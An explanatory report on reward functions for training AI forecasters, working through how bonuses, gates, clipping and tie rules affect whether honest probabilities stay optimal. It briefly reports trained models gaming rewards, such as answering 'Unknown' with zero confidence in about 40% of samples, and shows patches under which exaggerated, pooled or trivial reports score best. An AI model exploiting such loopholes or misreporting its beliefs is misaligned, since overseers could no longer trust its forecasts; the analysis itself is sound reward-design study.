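# Whether Patched Reward Functions for AI Forecasters Still Elicit Honest Beliefs

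## What is an honest forecast, and why do designers patch the reward?

A probability forecast states how likely an uncertain event is, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 15% chance that a government falls before June. Meteorologists have long issued and graded such forecasts. AI developers have recently begun training large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to forecast elections, prices, court rulings and wars. The training uses a reward, a number that a program computes from the forecast and the eventual outcome. If the reward is well chosen, a model gets the highest reward on average by stating the probability its evidence supports. Developers often find that such a reward, used alone, leaves behaviour they dislike, so they add to it. Given a few definitions, it is largely a matter of arithmetic to check whether the truthful number still gets the highest average reward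 after this change.

### One question and a belief of 0.7

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of training questions, including whether US consumer prices would show a year-on-year rise of at least 4.0% in the March 2026 report. Suppose a forecaster's information supports a probability of 0.7. That probability is the forecaster's belief, q, and the probability the forecaster states is the report, p. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A scoring rule is a function S(p, y) that assigns the report a score once the outcome is known, and higher scores are better here.

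The two most important scoring rules are the Brier reward and the log reward. The Brier reward, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is minus the squared gap between report and outcome, −(p − y)². The log reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, which is log p if the event occurs and log(1 − p) if it does not. Since the forecaster reports before learning y, we compare reports by their expected reward, 0.7 × S(p, 1) + 0.3 × S(p, 0).

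| Report | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Expected Brier | Expected log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | **−0.21** | **−0.61** |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | minus infinity |

Both rules give the highest expected reward when a forecaster who believes 0.7 reports 0.7. For the Brier reward, the expected reward is −(p − q)² − q(1 − q), where p is the report and q is the belief. The second term depends only on how uncertain the event is. The first term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when p = q. Hedging down to 0.5 and exaggerating up to 0.9 both lower the expected reward by 0.04. The log reward penalizes these two errors by different amounts, and it has no lower limit when a forecaster claims certainty and is wrong.

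A score is strictly proper if its expected value is highest only when the report equals the belief, whatever the belief is. It is weakly proper if the truthful report is always among the best reports but may tie with others. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents both conditions. Consider a score that gives 1 for a report on the right side of 50% and 0 otherwise. With a belief of 0.7, every report above 0.5 has an expected score of 0.7, so the forecaster has no reason to report 0.7 rather than 0.51 or 0.99. Some natural-looking scores fail even the weak condition. One is −|p − y|, the negative of the distance between report and outcome. With the same belief of 0.7, its expected value is −0.42 for reporting 0.7 and −0.30 for reporting 1.0, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score by claiming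 certainty.

### How the reward reaches the model

Developers usually train on questions that have already resolved, but after the model's knowledge ends, so it cannot recall the answers. Turtel and colleagues built 8,041 questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and showed the model only material from before each question's cutoff date. For each training question, the model generated eight separate lines of reasoning, each ending in a probability. A program scored each probability against the outcome and subtracted the average of the eight scores. Training then made above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. This is the core of GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that most of these projects use in some form. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with live events. The model makes four forecasts per question in the evening,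 and the system scores them a day later, when the answers come in.

A single outcome is a poor guide to which probability was best. Suppose four sampled forecasts on the inflation question are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the evidence supports 0.7. If prices do rise by 4%, the 0.9 forecast scores best and training reinforces it most. If they do not, training most reinforces the 0.5 forecast. The honest forecast of 0.7 comes out ahead only when the two cases are weighted by 0.7 and 0.3. Its average advantage is then +0.0225, against +0.0125 for the 0.6 forecast and −0.0175 for both the 0.5 and 0.9 forecasts. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, makes the same point with the example of a forecaster who gives a die the correct 1/6 probability of landing on six and never earns the top reward on any roll.

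Levy also tested how much this noise hurts training. Levy took school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75 and randomly replaced each answer with 0 or 100, using the true answer as the percentage chance of 100. Of two training runs on these random answers, one ended closer to a model trained on the exact answers, and the other ended closer to a model rewarded only for formatting. Two runs of a small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that a reward with the correct incentive can still provide only a weak training signal.

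### What "honest" covers

In this report, a forecast is honest if the probability the forecaster reports equals the probability its available information supports. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this definition precise in *AlphaBet*. They train a model to search for news before it forecasts, and they distinguish three probabilities: the one supported by everything published up to the forecast date, the one supported by what the model found, and the one the model reports. They say a model has an information gap if it searches badly and misses the decisive article, and a reporting gap if it finds the article but reports a probability other than the one its findings support. Honesty concerns only the reporting gap, so an honest forecaster can be quite inaccurate.

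Honesty also differs from calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the data of Turtel and colleagues, events happened in 27.0% of training questions and 28.5% of test questions. A forecaster that answered 27% every time would have a calibration error of 1.5 percentage points on the test questions, compared with 4.3 for the best-calibrated of the five models they trained. Its average Brier reward would be about −0.204, worse than the untrained model's −0.186 and the best trained model's −0.165. If that forecaster had also read the articles and had reason to give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%, it would be almost perfectly calibrated but dishonest on nearly every question.

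The theory does not depend on whether a language model believes things the way a person does, and it would apply unchanged to a spreadsheet. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a forecast by the information available before the moment of decision, without reference to a state of mind. "Honest" therefore implies less blame here than in ordinary speech. A model that misreads its evidence can show exactly the same reporting gap as one that reads it correctly but reports something else, and a score that depends only on the report and the outcome does not distinguish between them.

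### Forecasts that avoid blame

A trivial forecast avoids a large penalty but gives little information. For example, forecasting 50% on every question earns a Brier reward of −0.25 whatever happens. Always forecasting the base rate, the overall frequency with which such questions resolve "yes", scores better, and on some question sets it scores surprisingly well. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a public training recipe, scales the Brier reward so that a perfect forecast earns 1. On its test questions, a constant 0.5 earns 0.7500 and a constant base rate earns 0.7709. One of the two models in the recipe started at 0.7998 and reached 0.8294 after training, which is less than 0.06 above the constant base rate.

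The Metaculus forecasting platform spreads out the differences by rescaling the log score so that a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Scott Jeen, Matthew Aitchison and the forecasting company Mantic use this scale in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Answering 18.8% every time, the "yes" rate of the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Their model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 after.

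A strictly proper reward already gives these constant forecasts a lower score, on average, than an informed forecast, but training may never move the model away from them. If all eight sampled forecasts are 27%, they all receive the same reward, so none beats the group average and the training step has nothing to reinforce.

A model that must write its own answer and state its confidence in it can also avoid any penalty under the Brier reward by answering "Unknown" with zero confidence. The answer is wrong, but zero confidence is accurate for a wrong answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) found such answers in roughly 40% of samples from a model trained on the Brier reward alone.

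A forecaster that can choose its questions can also raise its average reward by picking near-certain events, without misreporting its beliefs or becoming more skilled. The highest expected Brier reward on a question is −q(1 − q), which is −0.21 for a belief of 0.7 and about −0.01 for a belief of 0.99.

Designers also face the opposite difficulty, which *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the simple reward structure problem. A wrong proof seldom gives the right answer to a hard mathematics problem, but a forecaster can say 0% or 100% with no supporting evidence and often get a high reward. The paper proposes extra rewards for sound reasoning and for good answers to related subquestions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report that some of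 their models drifted into gibberish or switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence. They subtracted reward for both, and for a missing explanation.

Penalising empty-looking forecasts is difficult because such a forecast may be the right one. Fifty per cent is the only honest answer for a fair coin, and may be for a close election that is still far off. The base rate is also honest when the forecaster has nothing else to go on. If a designer tries to discourage noncommittal forecasts by subtracting 0.05 from the score of every report strictly between 40% and 60%, a forecaster who believes 50% expects a score of −0.30 for reporting it and −0.26 for reporting 60%. Reporting 60% is also best for forecasters who believe 55% or 60%. These three beliefs now share a best report, an effect called pooling, so a reader who sees "60%" can't tell which one the forecaster holds. The penalty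 removes honest reports of 50% along with lazy ones, because a report doesn't show how the forecaster arrived at it.

### The patches in use

A patch is any term, condition or transformation that a designer adds to a scoring rule to change behaviour. The resulting reward is the composite score. The simplest patch is a bonus for being right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), models answer a question and state their confidence, and the reward combines a fixed bonus for a correct answer with a proper score for the confidence.

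Other bonuses favour confident answers. In *SEVA* (2026), a system that checks factual claims against their sources, one term of the reward adds 0.15 times the stated confidence when the verdict is right and subtracts 0.10 times the confidence when it is wrong. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) shows that the usual right-or-wrong reward for reasoning models contains a similar term. That reward equals a Brier score plus a "sharpening" term that favours concentrating on one answer. The paper makes the weight on the sharpening term adjustable, and setting it to zero leaves only the Brier score.

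Gates give or withhold reward depending on a condition. Lee and colleagues describe a 2024 project in which Halawi and colleagues counted a forecast as correct only if it was within 15 percentage points of the prediction-market price, on the side of the eventual outcome. If the market was at 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. Tan and colleagues discuss a quiz rule from Kalai and colleagues that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 75% sure.

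Market prices can also serve as a baseline. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, compares an agent's Brier score with the market's and puts the expected margin over a heavily traded market at only 0.01 to 0.03.

| Patch | What it does to the score | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for being right | Adds a payment for a correct answer | *Beyond Binary Rewards*: correctness plus a confidence score |
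| Bonus for boldness | Pays more for higher confidence | *SEVA*: +0.15 or −0.10 times confidence |
| Gate | Pays or withholds on a condition | Lee and colleagues, on Halawi's 15-point window |
| Floor | Limits extreme probabilities or losses | Turtel and colleagues: limits of 0.001 and 0.999 |
| Format penalty | Charges for unreadable output | Han and colleagues: −1 for an invalid probability |
| Comparison with a baseline | Measures the forecast against a reference | *Foresight Arena*: Brier score against the market |

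Several systems from 2026 do without most of this. Han and colleagues use only the Brier reward and a penalty for an invalid probability, and forecasts generally improved over eight days of training. The Thinking Machines recipe is equally simple, giving a malformed answer 0, the same as a confident forecast that proves entirely wrong. Ye and colleagues add small penalties for badly formatted answers and for calls to nonexistent search tools, and their model's Brier score (the conventional version, where lower is better) fell from 0.731 to 0.626. A nearly plain reward is therefore enough to improve forecasts on questions with a fixed list of outcomes. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* likewise uses the Brier reward alone for yes/no questions and adds a bonus for accuracy only where the model has to supply the answer itself.

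## How can you tell whether a patched score is still strictly proper?

A designer could check strict propriety one belief at a time, or use an equivalent condition that can be shown in a single drawing. John McCarthy published this condition in 1956. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) quotes his version, "any convex function of a set of probabilities may serve", and notes that he left out the proofs. Leonard Savage worked out the theory in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery (2005) proved a more general theorem in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*.

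### One line for each report

The reward for a report p is S(p, 0) if the event does not happen and S(p, 1) if it does. If the forecaster believes the event has probability q, the expected reward is q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). Plotted against q, each report's expected reward is a straight line from S(p, 0) at q = 0 to S(p, 1) at q = 1.

Let G(q) be the expected reward of a forecaster who believes q and reports q. The score is proper exactly when G is convex (its curve bends upward like a bowl) and each report's line is a supporting line. A supporting line touches the curve at the report p and never rises above it. If the curve also has no straight stretches, each line touches it only once and the score is strictly proper.

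For the Brier reward, the bowl is G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is 0 at both edges and −0.25 in the middle. The line for a report of 0.7 runs from −0.49 at the left edge to −0.09 at the right edge. It touches the bowl at a belief of 0.7, at a height of −0.21, and lies below the bowl by (q − 0.7)² everywhere else. At a belief of 0.5 the gap is 0.04, which is the expected reward a forecaster who believes 0.5 loses by reporting 0.7. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains how to work in reverse and construct a proper score from any smooth bowl, by drawing the tangent at the report and reading off the two payoffs where the tangent meets the edges.

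If a score is proper, no line rises above G, because wherever one did, a misreport would beat the truth. G is therefore the maximum of all the lines at each belief, and the maximum of a set of straight lines is always convex. Conversely, if no line rises above G, no misreport beats the truth, so the score is proper by definition.

A strictly proper score needs both a strictly convex G and supporting lines, meaning that the line for each report touches G at that report and never rises above it. The distance score, −|p − y|, which favours claims of certainty, meets only the first condition. Its curve is G(q) = −2q(1 − q), a bowl twice as deep as the Brier score's. At 0.7 the curve has a slope of 0.8, but the line for a report of 0.7 has a slope of 0.4, so it crosses the curve. A forecaster who believes 0.6 therefore expects −0.46 from reporting 0.7 and −0.48 from reporting 0.6. A designer who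 plotted only the average reward of truthful forecasts would miss this problem. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) uses the distance score as a cautionary example.

### A proper score as a collection of bets

If the composite score has a formula, it is often easier to work with slopes. Let S′(p, 1) and S′(p, 0) be the rates at which the two payoffs change as the report rises. A smooth score is proper exactly when some function w(p), never negative, satisfies both

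S′(p, 1) = (1 − p)·w(p) and S′(p, 0) = −p·w(p).

*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) traces this result to Shuford and colleagues. The result holds because the slope of the expected reward is then q(1 − p)w(p) − (1 − q)p·w(p), which simplifies to (q − p)·w(p). Moving the report p toward the belief q therefore never lowers the expected reward.

The test divides the slope of the "yes" payoff by 1 − p and the slope of the "no" payoff by −p. The two results must be the same function of p, which must never be negative. The Brier reward gives 2 both times, and the log reward gives 1/(p(1 − p)) both times. The distance score fails because it gives 1/(1 − p) and 1/p, which are equal only at p = 50%.

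Mark Schervish showed in 1989 that every proper score is a collection of bets at prices t between 0 and 1, with w(t) as the amount staked at price t, plus a term that depends only on the outcome. Each bet is a ticket that costs t and pays 1 if the event happens. A forecaster who believes the event has probability q expects a profit of q − t, and so wants the ticket only if q is above t. The forecaster gets the ticket whenever the reported probability p is at least t. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the same bet as a penalty of 1 − t for missing a ticket that would have paid and t for holding one that did not.

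With the Brier reward, the stake is 2 at every price. A forecaster who believes 0.7 but reports 0.9 buys all the tickets priced between 0.7 and 0.9, and pays more for each than they believe it is worth. The expected losses add up to 0.04, which matches the penalty for exaggeration found by direct calculation. The log reward stakes far more at the extremes. Its stake is 4 at a price of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, and *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) notes that it grows without limit towards 0 and 1. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) quotes the economist Reinhard Selten, who found it unacceptable to treat small differences between small probabilities so seriously.

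A proper score is strictly proper exactly when its bets put some stake in every interval of prices, however narrow. If a score has no bets between 0.4 and 0.6, reports of 41% and 59% get the same tickets and earn the same reward. The score that gives 1 for a report on the right side of 50% is an extreme case, because its entire stake is at one price. Clipping replaces every report outside a fixed range with the nearest limit, which removes the bets near the ends of the scale. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that clipping makes a strictly proper score only weakly proper.

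### Changes that are always safe

Two kinds of patch keep a strictly proper score strictly proper, so they need no further calculation. Multiplying the score by a positive constant rescales the expected reward but doesn't change which report maximizes it. Adding a term a(y) that depends only on the outcome adds the same amount, q·a(1) + (1 − q)·a(0), to the expected reward of every report, so the best report again stays the same. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call two scores equivalent if they differ only in these ways. The Thinking Machines recipe, in which a perfect forecast earns 1, is equivalent to the plain Brier reward.

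Patches that depend only on facts fixed before the report are just as harmless. A designer can add a term that depends on the question's topic, base rate or length, or count election questions double. The added term can even be a good predictor of the outcome, as long as the report can't influence the term. GRPO subtracts the average score of a group of eight answers from each answer's score, and that average nearly meets this condition. Seven of the eight scores come from other answers, and including the answer's own score only reduces the weight on that score from 1 to 7/8.

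Adding a second proper score is also safe, because reporting the forecaster's belief maximizes both expected scores. If one score is strictly proper and the other only weakly proper, the sum is still strictly proper, since any misreport lowers the first expected score and cannot raise the second. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, extend this rule to weighted mixtures of any number of strict scores. For forecasts with several parts, Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, score each part with its own proper rule and add the results. The total is strictly proper if each rule is and the parts together determine the whole forecast.

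Subtracting one proper score from another can produce a score that is not proper. *A simple integral representation of single-event scoring rules* (Pruss, 2026) shows that, for scores continuous at 0 and 1, the difference between two proper scores is proper only if its "yes" payoff never falls as the report rises, or equivalently its "no" payoff never rises. The Brier reward minus one tenth of the log reward fails this condition for reports below about 5% or above about 95%, where its weight, 2 − 0.1/(p(1 − p)), is negative. Forecasters whose beliefs lie between those limits also have a reason to misreport. The log reward for a wrong claim of certainty is minus infinity, so subtracting it gives such a claim an infinite expected reward for anyone who has any doubt about it. A forecaster who believes 0.7 would expect a higher reward from reporting 0.7 than from reporting 0.69 or 0.71, but a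 still higher one from reporting 1.0.

### Why a bonus on the report alone distorts it

Many patches add a bonus h(p) that depends only on the report, for example to reward bold forecasts or discourage reports of 50%. Adding such a bonus to a proper score makes the score improper unless the bonus is the same for all reports strictly between 0 and 1, in which case it doesn't change which of those reports has the highest expected score.

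When a smooth bonus h(p) is added, the slope of the expected reward for reporting p with belief q is (q − p)·w(p) + h′(p). At the truthful report, p = q, the first term is zero, leaving h′(q). If h′(q) is positive, the forecaster gains by reporting slightly more than q, and if it is negative, by reporting slightly less. Truthful reporting therefore stays optimal at every belief only if h′ is zero everywhere.

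Setting the slope in the same formula to zero gives the size of the distortion, p − q = h′(p)/w(p). The same h′(p) therefore moves the report less where w(p) is larger, which is where the score penalizes small misreports more. With 0.1p added to the reward, a forecaster who believes 0.7 maximizes expected reward by reporting 0.75 under the Brier score and about 0.72 under the log score.

For a yes/no event, the distance score −|p − y| equals −(p − y)² − p(1 − p), which is the Brier reward with a penalty for uncertain reports. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the slope of the expected reward with respect to p is 2(q − p) + (2p − 1) = 2q − 1. For any belief above 50%, this slope is positive at every report, so the best report is 100%.

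Step bonuses need a different argument because they are flat on both sides of the step, so checking h′ does not detect them. Under the Brier reward, a forecaster who believes q but reports p loses (p − q)² in expected reward. For honest reporting to stay optimal, the bonuses for any two reports can therefore differ by at most the square of the distance between them. A move from 0.5 to 0.7 can be split into 100 equal increments of 0.002. Each increment can change the bonus by at most 0.000004, so the whole move can change it by at most 0.0004. With 1,000 increments, the limit is 0.00004. Since the increments can be as small as we like, the bonus cannot change at all.

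The result holds for every proper score, smooth or not. In the representation that Pruss uses, the difference between the two payoffs, S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), is the slope of G. A bonus that depends only on the report adds the same amount to both payoffs, so it changes the height of G by h(q) but leaves the slope the same. This is possible everywhere only if h(q) is the same for every q. The one exception is at the ends of the scale. Under the log reward, a prize for reporting exactly 100% is harmless, because only a forecaster with no doubt at all would risk an infinite loss to get it.

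A small step in the reward can cause a large distortion in reports. Suppose a designer adds 0.01 to the Brier reward for any report of at least 80%. A forecaster who believes 0.72 loses 0.0064 by moving up to 0.80 and gains 0.01, so the move raises their expected score. The same is true for every belief between 0.70 and 0.80, so all of these forecasters report 80%. The width of this range is the square root of the bonus, so even a bonus of 0.0001 leads everyone with a belief between 0.79 and 0.80 to report 80%. More generally, a bonus whose highest and lowest values differ by B can move a Brier-scored report by at most √B.

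A step keeps a strictly proper score strictly proper if it is a fair bet at its own threshold. For a step at 80%, the designer could add 0.2 units when the event happens and subtract 0.8 units when it does not. A forecaster who believes exactly 80% then expects neither gain nor loss from the step, so the patch is another of Schervish's tickets.

Steps in the payoff can also come from outside the reward. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2012) considers a division head who estimates demand for a new product, knowing that the company will fund its development only if the estimate exceeds some threshold. If the division benefits from the funding, the division head's total payoff jumps at that threshold. Boutilier proves that a payment rule keeps the expert truthful exactly when the payment and the side benefit together form a proper score. For an AI forecaster,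 this means testing the whole reward, including any part that depends on how people use its forecasts.

### Which quantities can a score elicit at all?

Designers sometimes want a number other than a probability, such as an expected price or a measure of uncertainty. Statisticians call a property of a distribution elicitable if some score makes its true value the unique best report. For example, the mean is elicitable with squared error and the median with absolute error. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) credits the idea to Kent Osband's 1985 work and the word to Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008).

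Gneiting shows what happens when the score does not match the requested number. In a simulation of a volatile asset price, one forecaster knows the process exactly and reports the true mean each day, while another always reports 0.05. The informed forecaster has the lower squared error (5.07 versus 7.61) but a slightly higher absolute error (0.97 versus 0.96), because expected absolute error is minimized by the median rather than the mean. Reporting the median, which is 0.455 times the mean here, would lower the informed forecaster's absolute error to 0.86.

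Some properties are not elicitable, meaning that they have no suitable score. Osband found a simple test that detects many of them, known as the convex level-set condition. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable property, a mixture that chooses between them by coin toss must have that value too. This is because the expected score under the mixture is the average of the expected scores under the two distributions, so a report that is best under both is also best under the mixture.

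The mean passes the test, because mixing two distributions with a mean of 5 gives another with a mean of 5. The variance fails, because a quantity certain to be 0 and one certain to be 10 both have zero variance, but a fifty-fifty mixture of the two has a variance of 25. The same problem arises with yes/no events, whose variance is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of yes. Beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a variance of 0.16, but their even mixture, 0.5, has a variance of 0.25. So if a forecaster reports only the variance, no reward based on the outcome can make it report honestly.

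The variance is not elicitable alone, but Fissler and Ziegel show that it is elicitable together with the mean. Two ordinary scores can elicit the mean and the mean of the squared outcome, and the variance is the second minus the square of the first. However, a property can pass the level-set test and still not be elicitable. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) gives the mode, the most likely value, as an example.

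### What an improper score elicits

Even an improper composite score usually makes some report best for each belief, and a designer can use Gneiting's results to work out which one. If each report's expected score is drawn as a line against the forecaster's belief, the best report at any belief is the one with the highest line. The composite is truthful if the best report always equals the belief, distorted but one-to-one if some best reports differ from the belief but no two beliefs share one, and pooling if different beliefs lead to the same report.

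In a truthful composite, forecasters maximize their expected score only by reporting what they believe. In a one-to-one composite, the best report differs from the belief, but each report is best for only one belief, so a reader who knows the rule can work backwards from the report. Weighting the outcomes produces a one-to-one composite. For example, a designer who worries that "yes" outcomes are rare might double the Brier reward whenever the event happens. Gneiting proves that forecasters do best under such a score if they multiply each outcome's probability by its weight, rescale the results to sum to one, and report those. A belief of 0.2 gives 0.4 for "yes" and 0.8 for "no", so the best report is 0.4/1.2, or 33%. The belief behind a report p is p/(2 − p).

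Such weights are easy to introduce by accident. Meteorologists often use skill scores, which divide a forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast by the largest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. The largest possible improvement depends on the reference forecast's score, which depends on the outcomes, so dividing by it weights the outcomes differently. Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the advantage of misreporting under the Brier skill score becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

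A composite score pools beliefs when the same report has the highest expected score for a whole range of them. The 0.01 bonus for reports of at least 80% does this by making 80% the best report for every belief from 0.70 to 0.80. A reader who sees a report of 80% can't recover the exact belief, even if they know the scoring rule. Weakly proper scores can lose the same information when several reports tie for the highest expected score.

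Brehmer and Gneiting study a family of scores that contains all three cases. For a yes/no event, the penalty is the distance between report and outcome, raised to a power α. If α is above 1, the odds of the best report equal the odds of the belief raised to the power 1/(α − 1).

| Belief | Best report, α = 3 | Best report, α = 2 (Brier) | Best report, α = 1.5 | Best report, α = 1 (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
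| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |

The forecaster hedges when α = 3 and exaggerates when α = 1.5, but in both cases different beliefs still lead to different reports. When α is 1 or less, every belief above 50% leads to the same report.

Inverting the rule to recover the model's belief is less useful in practice than in theory. With α = 1.5, a report of 99.0% corresponds to a belief of about 90.9%, and a report of 99.5% to one of about 93.4%, so a half-point error in the report becomes a 2.5-point error in the recovered belief. The inversion also assumes that training has taught the model to give its best report. Anyone who sees only the published forecast will assume it is the model's belief.

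A composite reward can let you recover a forecaster's belief in one range but not in another. With the Brier reward plus 0.1p, the best report is 5 percentage points above the belief for beliefs up to 95%, so subtracting 5 points recovers the belief. For any belief of 95% or higher, the best report is 100%, so you can't tell those beliefs apart.

### A numerical check

A designer who prefers not to do the algebra can find the best reports with a short program.

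1. Write the reward as a single function of the report and the outcome, using the number that training will actually receive. Include any clipping, rounding and penalties, and hold side facts such as the base rate at realistic values.
2. Take beliefs from 1% to 99% in steps of one point, and reports from 0% to 100% in steps of a tenth of a point. Add reports just above and just below every threshold in the code. For each pair, calculate q·S(p, 1) + (1 − q)·S(p, 0). This takes about 100,000 calculations, which a laptop finishes in moments.
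3. For each belief, record the best report and any others that tie with it. If the best report is always unique and equal to the belief, the score is strictly proper to within the accuracy of the grid.
4. If it is not, plot the best report against the belief. A curve that rises steadily away from the diagonal means that the beliefs are recoverable. Flat stretches and ties mean pooling, and a vertical jump marks reports that no forecaster would choose.
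5. Calculate how much expected reward an honest forecaster gives up compared with the best report, and how much a five-point misreport costs. Under the plain Brier reward the second figure is only 0.0025, so a patch that looks negligible beside the total reward can still outweigh it.
6. Repeat the exercise for other values of the side facts and for every patch weight under consideration, since a composite that is truthful at one setting can pool beliefs at another.

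## Which bonuses leave truthful probabilities optimal?

When a forecaster is asked for the probability that consumer prices will rise by 4%, the possible outcomes are fixed in advance. In such cases, adding a bonus that is itself at least weakly proper keeps a strictly proper score strictly proper, however large the bonus is. With any other bonus, some forecaster gains by misreporting once the bonus is large enough, because the gain grows with the bonus while the loss under the original score stays the same. A bonus that depends only on the report distorts reports however small it is.

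### A bonus for the right side of 50%

Suppose a designer adds a bonus of b to the Brier reward whenever the forecast is on the right side of 50%. On its own, this bonus is only weakly proper, because a truthful forecast maximizes the expected bonus but so does any other forecast on the same side. Only the truthful probability maximizes the expected Brier reward, so the sum is strictly proper for any positive b.

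The bonus is also a fair bet for a forecaster who believes the event is 50% likely. Moving a forecast from just below 50% to just above it gains b if the event happens and loses b if it does not, so the move is worthwhile only if the forecaster believes the event is more than 50% likely.

The bonus raises the penalty for reporting a probability on the opposite side of 0.5 from the forecaster's belief. Under the Brier reward alone, a forecaster who believes 0.55 but reports 0.45 loses 0.01 in expected reward. With b = 1, the loss is 0.11. The penalty for misreports on the same side as the belief is unchanged. In GRPO, the bonus cancels out of the group comparison whenever all eight sampled forecasts are on the same side.

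A report of exactly 50% needs its own rule. Dimitriadis and colleagues give it half credit whatever the outcome, which keeps the score proper, though some other choices do not.

### Penalised scores and exact ties

*Superior Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Evaluation of Single-Label Multi-Class Classification Tasks* (Ahmadian, Ghatee and Wahlström, 2024) extends the idea to more than two outcomes. Its score is meant for choosing between versions of a classifier, a model that assigns each item to one of several classes. In the paper's example, the second of three classes is the true one. A forecast of (33%, 34%, 33%) gives that class the highest probability and earns a Brier reward, summed over the three classes, of −0.653. A forecast of (51%, 49%, 0%) earns a higher reward, −0.520, even though it gives the highest probability to the wrong class.

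A score is called "superior" if every correct call scores better than every incorrect one. Subtracting a penalty whenever the class given the highest probability is wrong makes the Brier and log scores superior. With c classes, the penalty is (c − 1)/c for the Brier score and log c for the log score. For three classes, the Brier penalty is 0.667, which lowers the wrong call's score to −1.187.

The 2024 paper says that both penalised scores are strictly proper, but its proof assumes that an honest forecaster never incurs the penalty. A forecaster who honestly reports (50%, 30%, 20%) incurs it half the time. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) gives a valid proof. Suppose the score picks a single class with the highest reported probability and applies the penalty if that class is wrong. The expected penalty is then its size times one minus the forecaster's belief in the picked class.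 An honest report minimises this because the picked class is then one the forecaster considers most likely. The penalty is therefore weakly proper, and adding a penalty of any non-negative size to a strictly proper score gives a strictly proper total.

The proof works only if the score picks exactly one class, even when two tie for first place. Ahmadian compares three conventions for handling such ties. The table applies them to a yes/no event with a bonus of 1 added to the Brier reward.

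| How an exact tie counts | Bonus for reporting 50% | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One side wins, by a fixed order | 1 if that side happens | Strictly proper |
| Both sides count as right | Always 1 | 50% is the best report for beliefs from 13% to 87% |
| Neither side counts as right | Always 0 | A belief of exactly 50% has no best report |

If a 50% report counts as right whichever outcome occurs, a forecaster who believes 0.7 loses 0.04 by reporting 50% but gains 0.3 in expected bonus, because the bonus is now certain instead of 70% likely. The same happens with more classes. For a belief of (50%, 30%, 20%), Ahmadian finds that an even three-way split beats the honest report once the penalty exceeds 0.093. With 13 classes and the published penalty, the even split beat the honest report for 2,999 of 3,000 randomly drawn beliefs. A patch meant to reward accuracy thus gives its highest expected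 reward to a trivial forecast. The 2024 algorithm also counts ties as right, because it applies the penalty only if some other class has strictly more probability than the true one.

If a 50% report counts as right for neither outcome, the failure is narrower but occurs at any bonus size. A forecaster who believes exactly 50% gets no bonus for saying so, but expects a bonus of 0.5 for saying 50.1%. Saying 50.01% is slightly better, and moving still closer to 50% without reaching it always improves the expected reward.

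Ahmadian points out that a network with real-valued outputs almost never produces an exact tie, so the problem does not affect the published experiments. A language model that writes its probabilities as text can produce one whenever it writes "50%". Breaking ties in a fixed order closes the loophole. So does splitting the credit equally among the tied classes, because the forecaster's expected credit is then the average of its beliefs in those classes, which can't exceed its highest belief.

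Since honesty does not limit the size of the penalty, the designer can set it on other grounds. Ahmadian shows that any Brier penalty above (c − 2)/2c makes the score superior. That is 0.167 for three classes, a quarter of the published value, and zero for yes/no events, where a forecast on the right side of 50% always outscores one on the wrong side anyway. A much larger penalty turns the score into little more than a count of errors. According to Ahmadian, the released code averages the Brier terms over the classes but leaves the penalty as it is, so its effective size with ten classes is 9 rather than 0.9. (The pseudocode in the 2024 paper scales both.)

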